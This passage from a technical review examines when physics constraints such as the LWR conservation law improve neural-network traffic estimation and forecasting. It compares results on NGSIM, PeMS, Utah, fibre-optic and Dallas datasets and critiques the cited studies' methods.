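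|---|---|---|
| SPSA (random changes to parameters) | 3.59 | 18.1% |
| Simulation-in-the-loop optimisation | 3.71 | 5.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 9.6% |
| Default settings | 5.06 | 39.8% |
| Bayesian calibration of car-following | 5.93 | 32.9% |

SPSA matched the counts best, but its speed error was more than three times that of the second method. The difference between their count errors was smaller than the variation between runs, which made it too small to tell which simulation was better. The genetic algorithm matched the counts less well than SPSA but had about half its speed error. Hickert and colleagues had tuned both methods on counts alone.

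The simulations got worse on larger networks. On a full four-mile, two-way model of Interstate 24, no method adequately reproduced the stop-and-go waves in the recorded traffic. Results also depended on settings that researchers often leave out of calibration. A 10% change in one of these settings, such as the simulation's time step, could more than double the speed error.

The August 2026 working paper has a full table of results only for the small network, whose "true" traffic was simulated, and it tests simulators, not neural networks. But the problem applies to any model judged only by detector counts, including those with conservation built in. Checking speeds between detectors, or whether stop-and-go waves are present, provides a separate test.

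### A procedure for checking a model

The following order puts data problems first, because they can make a good model fail the later checks.

1. Find out which quantities the dataset measures and which someone calculated from the others. If it has only speeds, leave out steps 4 to 6 and 8, and compare wave speeds in step 7 with those seen on similar roads.
2. Check the position, order and direction of the detectors, and look for ramps between them. Compare daily totals at neighbouring detectors, and exclude stretches with large unexplained imbalances from the conservation checks.
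3. Measure accuracy. For a forecaster, use dates after the training period. For an estimator, hide groups of neighbouring sensors so that it cannot simply interpolate between close ones. Report congested periods separately.
4. Count the predictions with negative flow or density, density above the jam density, or flow above capacity.
5. Calculate the imbalance on each stretch at the finest time resolution available, including ramp flows and changes in the number of vehicles on the road. Add up the imbalances over the whole forecast to see whether they accumulate.
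6. Repeat step 5 with the measured readings. Investigate a model whose imbalance is much larger or much smaller than that of the data, and compare residuals only between models with similar accuracy.
7. Follow several congestion fronts over a few kilometres. Compare their predicted speeds with the shock formula, using measured flows and densities, and check that the fronts start at the right place and time.
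8. Plot predicted flow against predicted density, and compare the congested part with measurements from the same detectors.
9. If the model includes a physics term or constraint, retrain it without that part and repeat steps 3 to 8.

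## When physical constraints improve accuracy and when they do not

Retraining a model without its physics, the last step of that procedure, is the most direct way to test whether the physics makes predictions more accurate. Most researchers who have done this were estimating traffic between detectors. In their experiments, adding a traffic equation usually helped most when there were few sensors, but results on ordinary five-minute detector data conflict. Controlled comparisons for forecasting are rare, and the clearest one shows a gain of about 1%.

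### Hiding more and more sensors

Lazareva and Tarakanov hid between 30% and 90% of the interior sensors on four freeway corridors and scored density estimates only at the hidden ones. Two corridors, on US-101 and Interstate 80, come from the NGSIM camera recordings of congested traffic, with each 40-foot cell of road treated as a sensor that reports every five seconds. The other two, from PeMS04 and PeMS08, are chains of 24 loop detectors with ten hours of five-minute readings.

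The table gives the relative error, averaged over five runs with different hidden sensors. The PINN is the loss-conditioned one described earlier, and "no physics" is a network of the same size trained without the traffic equation. Nearest neighbours averages the closest readings, and a Gaussian process interpolates assuming that density varies smoothly.

| Road, share hidden | PINN | No physics | Nearest neighbours | Gaussian process | Kalman filter |
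|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-101, 30% | 0.262 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 0.190 | 0.488 |
| US-101, 70% | 0.278 | 0.303 | 0.251 | 0.230 | 0.538 |
| US-101, 90% | 0.351 | 0.569 | 0.445 | 0.471 | 0.661 |
| I-80, 30% | 0.248 | 0.198 | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.434 |
| I-80, 70% | 0.274 | 0.285 | 0.252 | 0.276 | 0.492 |
| I-80, 90% | 0.389 | 0.527 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.663 |
| PeMS04, 30% | 0.444 | 0.537 | 0.582 | 0.548 | 0.547 |
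| PeMS04, 70% | 0.610 | 0.585 | 0.636 | 1.058 | 0.584 |
| PeMS04, 90% | 0.579 | 0.634 | 0.704 | 0.708 | 0.571 |
| PeMS08, 30% | 0.406 | 0.544 | 0.486 | 0.507 | 0.585 |
| PeMS08, 70% | 0.421 | 0.569 | 0.502 | 0.708 | 0.597 |
| PeMS08, 90% | 0.488 | 0.594 | 0.507 | 0.514 | 0.639 |

With 30% of the sensors hidden, the network without physics was more accurate than the PINN on both NGSIM roads. The PINN became more accurate somewhere between 50% and 70%, and at 90% its error was 38% lower on US-101 and 26% lower on I-80.

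Simple interpolation was harder to beat. With 85% of the sensors hidden, the difference between the PINN and nearest neighbours was within the variation between runs. With 90% hidden, the PINN was better in all five runs on US-101 and in four of five on I-80. Tuning the interpolation methods on the visible sensors narrowed its lead to about 0.05 on US-101, which was within the variation between runs, and 0.03 on I-80. Lazareva and Tarakanov point out that the PINN with 15% of the sensors matched the plain network with 30%, but nearest neighbours with 30% was more accurate than either.

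Even with most sensors hidden, the NGSIM roads have denser sensor coverage than a real freeway. The US-101 section has 56 cells, so hiding 90% of the interior cells leaves a sensor roughly every 100 metres. Operators never have the dense coverage at which physical constraints reduced accuracy, but they also don't get readings every five seconds.

The PeMS corridors are closer to what an operator has. On PeMS08, the PINN was the most accurate method at every level of coverage. On PeMS04, it was best with 30%, 50% and 85% of the sensors hidden, and the Kalman filter was best at 70% and 90%. The PINN's error on PeMS04 fell from 0.610 to 0.495 when the hidden share rose from 70% to 85%, which having fewer sensors doesn't explain. With only 22 interior sensors, which ones are hidden probably matters about as much as the choice of method.

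Errors were high in absolute terms. On PeMS08 with 30% hidden, the PINN's error was 0.406, while using the average density everywhere would have given 0.485. Lazareva and Tarakanov do not claim that the estimates are ready for use, and consider them good enough to locate congestion but not to predict travel times or control ramp signals at the sparsest coverage. They also tested only single continuous roads, with no terms for ramps or junctions.

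### Conservation or smoothing

A traffic equation also discourages erratic estimates, so any other penalty that does so might have helped as much. To test this on US-101, Lazareva and Tarakanov replaced the traffic equation with a curvature penalty of the same weight. The error was 0.54 to 0.60, worse than with no penalty, while a PINN with tuned weights had errors of 0.23 to 0.32. They conclude that the gain comes from the conservation law.

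The curvature penalty is a weaker control than it appears. It did worse than no penalty, which mainly shows that its weight was too large, since a tiny weight would have left the network almost unchanged. The Gaussian process is a more useful comparison because it also assumes smoothness. With 90% hidden on US-101, its error was 0.471, compared with 0.569 for the plain network and 0.351 for the PINN. This suggests that smoothing could explain part of the gain but not all of it, although the comparison is rough because the Gaussian process is a different method.

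The Kalman filter used the same LWR model and Greenshields diagram as the PINN. Its error grew slowly as sensors were removed, and Lazareva and Tarakanov take this as a sign that imposing conservation by any method helps with sparse data. But on US-101 the filter did worse than predicting the average density, which had an error of 0.371 with 30% of sensors hidden. Changing the assumed sensor noise by a factor of three changed the filter's error by less than 0.05. A poor fundamental diagram may have hurt the filter more than the PINN, because the filter uses the diagram to move traffic forward at every step.

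Physical constraints also made estimates less sensitive to random sensor noise. With half the US-101 sensors hidden, adding noise with a standard deviation of 50% of the reading raised the plain network's error from 0.220 to 0.367, while the tuned PINN's error rose only from 0.231 to 0.235. The test did not include a constant bias, which would not average out along the road as random noise does.

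### Why an equation can help where there is no sensor

In the LWR model, a density travels along the road at a speed equal to the slope of the fundamental diagram at that density, as long as it meets no shock. If a detector in congestion reads 60 vehicles per kilometre at 8:00, then under the triangular diagram used earlier, the same density will be 500 metres upstream a minute and a half later. A detector's readings therefore determine the density over a region of space and time, not just at the detector. Interpolation methods have no such rule for extending a reading to other places and times. Lazareva and Tarakanov add that no method can recover the density at a point that cannot be traced back to a sensor in this way.

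They also prove a bound on the error over the whole road:

(error)² ≤ C × [(residual)² + (misfit to the data)²].

Here each term is a total over the region it covers. The residual can be calculated without sensors, so a small residual and a small misfit together guarantee a small error even between detectors. A network trained only on sensor readings has no such guarantee.

The guarantee requires the true traffic to follow the LWR equation with viscosity exactly and the data to include the initial density along the road. Real roads do not meet these conditions. The constant C can grow exponentially with the length of the period, and sharp fronts make it larger. The bound shows how physics can help, but it does not guarantee an estimate's accuracy when traffic departs from the fundamental diagram.

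### An experiment in which physics added almost nothing

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling*, tested Shi and colleagues' LWR and ARZ networks, which learn the fundamental diagram, on detector data from Utah. They counted a physics-informed model as a failure unless its error was more than 1% below that of both a purely data-driven model and a purely physical one. For each network, they tried 15 weights for the physics term and kept the best.

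| Network | Density error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| LWR, with physics | 0.6317 | 0.1996 |
| LWR, without physics | 0.6306 | 0.2008 |
| ARZ, with physics | 0.6284 | 0.1975 |
| ARZ, without physics | 0.6313 | 0.1999 |

The only gain above 1% was 1.2%, for speed in the ARZ network. Large losses were unlikely in this design because the 15 weights included zero, so the search could always select the plain network.

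Lei and colleagues also trained the networks on the physics term alone. The ARZ network's errors were then about 1.00 for both density and speed. An estimate of zero everywhere has an error of exactly 1 and satisfies the conservation law perfectly, so this result is weak evidence about whether the equation suits the road, although Lei and colleagues take it as a sign that the physics term was invalid.

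The LWR network trained only on physics, without any readings, had a density error of 0.6394, barely worse than the 0.6306 of the network trained on readings. The network trained on readings therefore probably learned little about density. The Utah experiment may show that these networks fitted density poorly, with or without physics.

### The gradient-angle condition

Lei and colleagues explain their result in terms of the gradients used in training. Each training step follows a combination of two gradients, one from the data and one from the physics. The ideal direction for a step is the one that would reduce the true prediction error fastest. According to their theorem, a combination comes closer to this direction than either gradient alone only if the ideal direction lies between the two gradients and is less than 90° from each.

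For example, in two dimensions, if the data gradient points 30° to the left of the ideal direction and the physics gradient points 30° to the right, an equal mixture points in the ideal direction. If the data gradient points 20° to the left and the physics gradient 50° to the left, every mixture points further from the ideal direction than the data gradient alone. Errors in the sensor readings or the traffic equation can easily put both gradients on the same side.

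With more than two parameters, however, a mixture of the data and physics gradients can be better than either one even if the ideal direction does not lie between them. For example, if the ideal direction is (0, 0, 1), the data gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the physics gradient is (−1, 1, 1), each gradient is 55° from the ideal direction, but their average, (0, 1, 1), is only 45° from it. A network has hundreds or thousands of parameters, so the ideal direction will almost never lie exactly between the two gradients.

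To measure how often combining the gradients helped, Lei and colleagues tried a step along the data gradient, the physics gradient and the combined gradient at every point in training. The combined step was the best of the three only 8.4% of the time for ARZ and 4.0% for LWR. But in their formulas, the combined gradient includes the loss weights, which multiply the data part by 100, while the other two gradients are unweighted. The steps therefore differ in length as well as direction, so the combined step could do worse simply because it is too long.

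They also examined how the loss changes around the trained networks, found mostly smooth surfaces, and concluded that the physics term did not make the loss harder to minimise. Huang and Agarwal, by contrast, attributed their poor results with shocks to unstable training, but the two experiments used very different data.

### Whether five-minute readings are too coarse

The other explanation that Lei and colleagues offer is the resolution of the data. They apply the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy (CFL) condition, a rule for computer simulations that advance traffic cell by cell. For the simulation to be stable, nothing may travel farther than one cell in one time step:

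(fastest speed × time step) / (cell length) ≤ 1.

The Utah detectors are between 113 and 1,191 metres apart. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the rule allows time steps of at most 3.8 to 39.7 seconds, depending on the spacing, but the data come every 300 seconds. Detectors would have to be at least 9 km apart to satisfy the rule at that interval. A PINN does not advance traffic in steps, so it can break the rule without becoming unstable. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the rule as a guide to whether data are detailed enough, and they write that successful applications consistently satisfy it.

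Later results contradict this. With detectors half a mile apart, the rule would require a reading about every 27 seconds, yet physical constraints improved accuracy on five-minute PeMS08 data. Even the US-101 recording breaks the rule, because its 40-foot cells would need readings every 0.4 seconds instead of every five. The rule is also an odd test of data quality, because removing detectors increases the spacing and makes the rule easier to satisfy, though Lei and colleagues note that wide spacing increases other errors.

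The rule is based on the fastest movement on the road, which may not be the relevant one. In the first section's example, the tail of the queue moves at 6.7 km/h, or about 560 metres in five minutes, which is less than the typical distance between Californian detectors. Five-minute readings are therefore frequent enough to track that queue, even though they miss quick changes in free-flowing traffic.

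Averaging over five minutes also preserves conservation. If vehicles are conserved at every moment, average flow and average density satisfy the same conservation law. But a model can get flow wrong if it multiplies average density by the plain average of speeds. In the earlier example of an area split evenly between free traffic at 100 km/h and a queue at 20 km/h, this gives 37.5 × 60 = 2,250 vehicles per hour, while the actual average flow was 1,350. A model that uses measured flow avoids this error.

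Lei and colleagues also derive what they call a lower bound on the error in the residual. Its leading terms are

(Δx/2) ∂²q/∂x² + (Δt/2) ∂²k/∂t²,

where Δx is the detector spacing and Δt the time between readings. The derivation replaces the network's exact derivatives with differences between neighbouring readings, and assumes that the errors from spacing and averaging do not cancel. A true lower bound has to hold even when they do.

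Errors from coarse readings can cancel completely. Suppose a congestion wave takes exactly five minutes to travel upstream from one detector to the next. After those five minutes, the upstream detector reads the density that the downstream detector read at the start. On the congested branch of the triangular diagram, the change in density over time then exactly balances the difference in flow along the road, so the residual calculated from the readings is zero.

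The bound for ARZ is larger because it adds error terms to the LWR bound. Lei and colleagues conclude that ARZ networks tend to do worse, but in their experiment the ARZ network was slightly more accurate than the LWR network for both density and speed.

### Why PeMS08 and Utah might differ

Neither the time between readings nor the detector spacing readily explains why physical constraints helped on PeMS08 but not in Utah. Both datasets have five-minute readings, and the Utah detectors are about 700 metres apart on average, close to the half mile (about 800 metres) that is usual in California.

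How the researchers tested the models may matter more. Lazareva and Tarakanov scored their network only at sensors whose readings it had never seen, where the equation can add the most. If some of the Utah test readings came from detectors that also supplied training readings, physics would have helped the plain network less. Adding physics probably also helps more when sensors are sparse and traffic is congested. Both were true in the Interstate 24 experiment described earlier, where adding a traffic equation roughly halved the error in speed.

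But these factors do not explain the PeMS08 result well. Lazareva and Tarakanov describe its traffic as close to free flow, so it has few shocks for the equation to reconstruct. The advantage over the plain network was also smaller with 90% of sensors hidden (18%) than with 30% hidden (25%).

The equation may have worked mainly as a smoother on this road. In free traffic at 100 km/h, if density rises by 10 vehicles per kilometre over an hour, the residual is zero when density differs by only 0.1 vehicles per kilometre between points one kilometre apart. The equation therefore pushes the estimate toward nearly uniform density between detectors, which is often about right when traffic flows freely. The curvature test used only US-101, so it cannot rule out this explanation for PeMS08.

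The studies also obtained their fundamental diagrams differently. Lazareva and Tarakanov fitted a fixed diagram to flow and density data before training, which gave their PINN information that the plain network lacked. Fitting the diagram only to data from visible sensors made little difference on US-101. The Utah networks learned the diagram during training, so they could reduce the residual by changing the diagram instead of improving the density estimate.

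A long, detailed recording such as the one from Interstate 24 could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could keep the same sensors hidden, average the readings over longer and longer intervals, and train each network with and without physics. If the accuracy gain from physics disappeared with five-minute averages in congestion but not in free flow, resolution would matter in the way Lei and colleagues suggest, and the PeMS08 result would probably be due to smoothing.

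### Correcting fibre-optic measurements

A traffic equation can also help correct poor measurements that already cover the whole road. *Leveraging distributed acoustic sensing for large-scale expressway traffic state perception* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this for communications cables buried beside expressways. A device at one end of the cable detects vibrations along the cable, which gives coarse maps of flow and speed. The maps contain errors, partly because the signals of vehicles driving side by side overlap.

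They simulated traffic and cable signals on seven highways to produce 7,322 samples. They used 60% of the samples to train networks to turn the coarse maps into accurate ones, and kept the rest for validation and testing. ResUNet is an image-processing network that preserves sharp edges, while the Fourier neural operator represents the map as a sum of waves. The table shows how each physics term changed the root mean square error compared with the same network without physics.

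| Network and physics term | Flow error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| ResUNet, conservation only | −31% | −13% |
| ResUNet, conservation and Greenshields diagram | −28% | −7% |
| ResUNet, ARZ | +67% | +61% |
| Fourier operator, conservation only | 0% | +1% |
| Fourier operator, conservation and Greenshields diagram | +44% | +6% |
| Fourier operator, ARZ | +69% | +35% |

The conservation law helped one network and made almost no difference to the other, so its benefit depends on the network as well as the data. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with the raw vibration signal as an extra input and found a similar pattern. (They count 16 physics-informed models in all, but this appears to include four networks without a physics term.)

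The poor ARZ results need not mean that ARZ describes traffic badly. Ma and colleagues suggest that its extra derivatives amplify noise and that one set of ARZ parameters did not suit all the roads. They also used the same fixed loss weights throughout, so a smaller weight on the ARZ term might have reduced accuracy less.

These maps also break the CFL rule. Their cells were at most 50 metres long, so at 30 metres per second the rule allows time steps of up to 1.7 seconds, but the maps used steps of at least 10 seconds. The conservation constraint still reduced ResUNet's errors by up to 31%. However, ResUNet had accurate simulated maps to learn from, which a PINN trained only on a few detectors does not.

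When Ma and colleagues replaced some of the coarse cable values with exact camera measurements, cameras every kilometre gave less accurate results than cameras every two kilometres. They suspect that the jumps between camera and cable values created large false derivatives in the conservation term. They did not repeat the test without that term, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

Even with conservation, the network needed further training to work on new roads. The best conservation model greatly underestimated flow on the real NGSIM recordings until the researchers trained it further on 495 samples from them.

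### Historical data as an alternative to physics

An agency may have past GPS speeds for every road but live readings from only a few detectors. In *Choosing Models for Network-Wide Freeway Speed Nowcasting and Forecasting*, Tu, Li and Mirzaei (2026) compared 18 methods for this situation on 4,127 freeway links around Dallas and Fort Worth, 643 of which have detectors. They trained the models on 15 weekdays of hourly speeds from all links. In the four-day test, the models received current speeds only for links with detectors.

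On links without detectors, the historical average had a root mean square error of 5.24 mph for the current hour. Interpolating the detector readings along the road reduced this to 4.48. A plain graph network reached 4.33, and DGAE, a graph network with physics-guided propagation, reached 4.34. These results show no advantage from the physics, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

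Information about which detectors were nearby on the road made a much larger difference. Four models that had to learn this from the data had errors of 5.06 to 5.10 mph. When Tu and colleagues gave them the interpolated readings as an extra input, their errors fell to between 4.29 and 4.34 mph.

Another graph network, IGNNK, was among the best methods in Dallas, with an error of 4.31 mph. On US-101 with 90% of the sensors hidden, its error was 0.999, about the same as estimating an empty road. Lazareva and Tarakanov caution that IGNNK is designed for large sensor networks, so a short road puts it at a disadvantage. IGNNK also had a history for every link in Dallas but no past readings from the hidden places on US-101. Such a history may provide much of the information that a traffic equation would otherwise supply.

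Neither detector data nor traffic equations help much far from a detector. Within a mile of one, the best Dallas model's error was about half that of the historical average (2.84 versus 5.96 mph). It was 14% lower between one and three miles away, and 3% lower between three and ten. A new queue between distant detectors does not affect any reading until it reaches one of them, and a traffic equation cannot reveal it before then.

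### Forecasting comparisons

These gains in estimation are weak evidence that constraints improve forecasts at monitored detectors, where the model already has recent readings from the location it must predict. In the clearest controlled test, the Sacramento experiment described earlier, the balance layer that Attari and colleagues added to a graph network reduced its average error by only about 1%.

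In the Dallas study's next-hour forecasts at links with detectors, DGAE had an error of 5.22 mph, compared with 5.09 mph for the plain graph network. In *Topology-aware Neural Flux Prediction Guided by Physics* (2025), physics-guided models had an average squared error of 0.0726 on a traffic network, 1.4% lower than the 0.0736 for purely data-driven models. Both studies compare different neural networks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of physics.

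Su, Sarvi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on a different task, forecasting speeds in regions without sensors. In *Generalising Traffic Forecasting to Regions without Traffic Observations*, they removed GenCast's LWR penalty and found higher errors, though they show the size of the change only in charts. The penalty mattered most for the version that describes each location with numbers from a language model. The complete model's root mean square errors were 0.8% to 1.8% lower than those of the best competing method on five datasets.

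This gain probably does not come from conserving vehicles. The datasets contain only speeds, so Su and colleagues use the Greenshields diagram to rewrite the LWR equation in terms of speed. The equation includes the rate at which speed changes along the road, but GenCast calculates how its forecast changes with the numbers that describe a location, such as 4,096 values derived from a text about nearby buildings and roads. Changing one of those values does not correspond to moving any particular distance along the road, so a small penalty does not mean that the forecast conserves vehicles.
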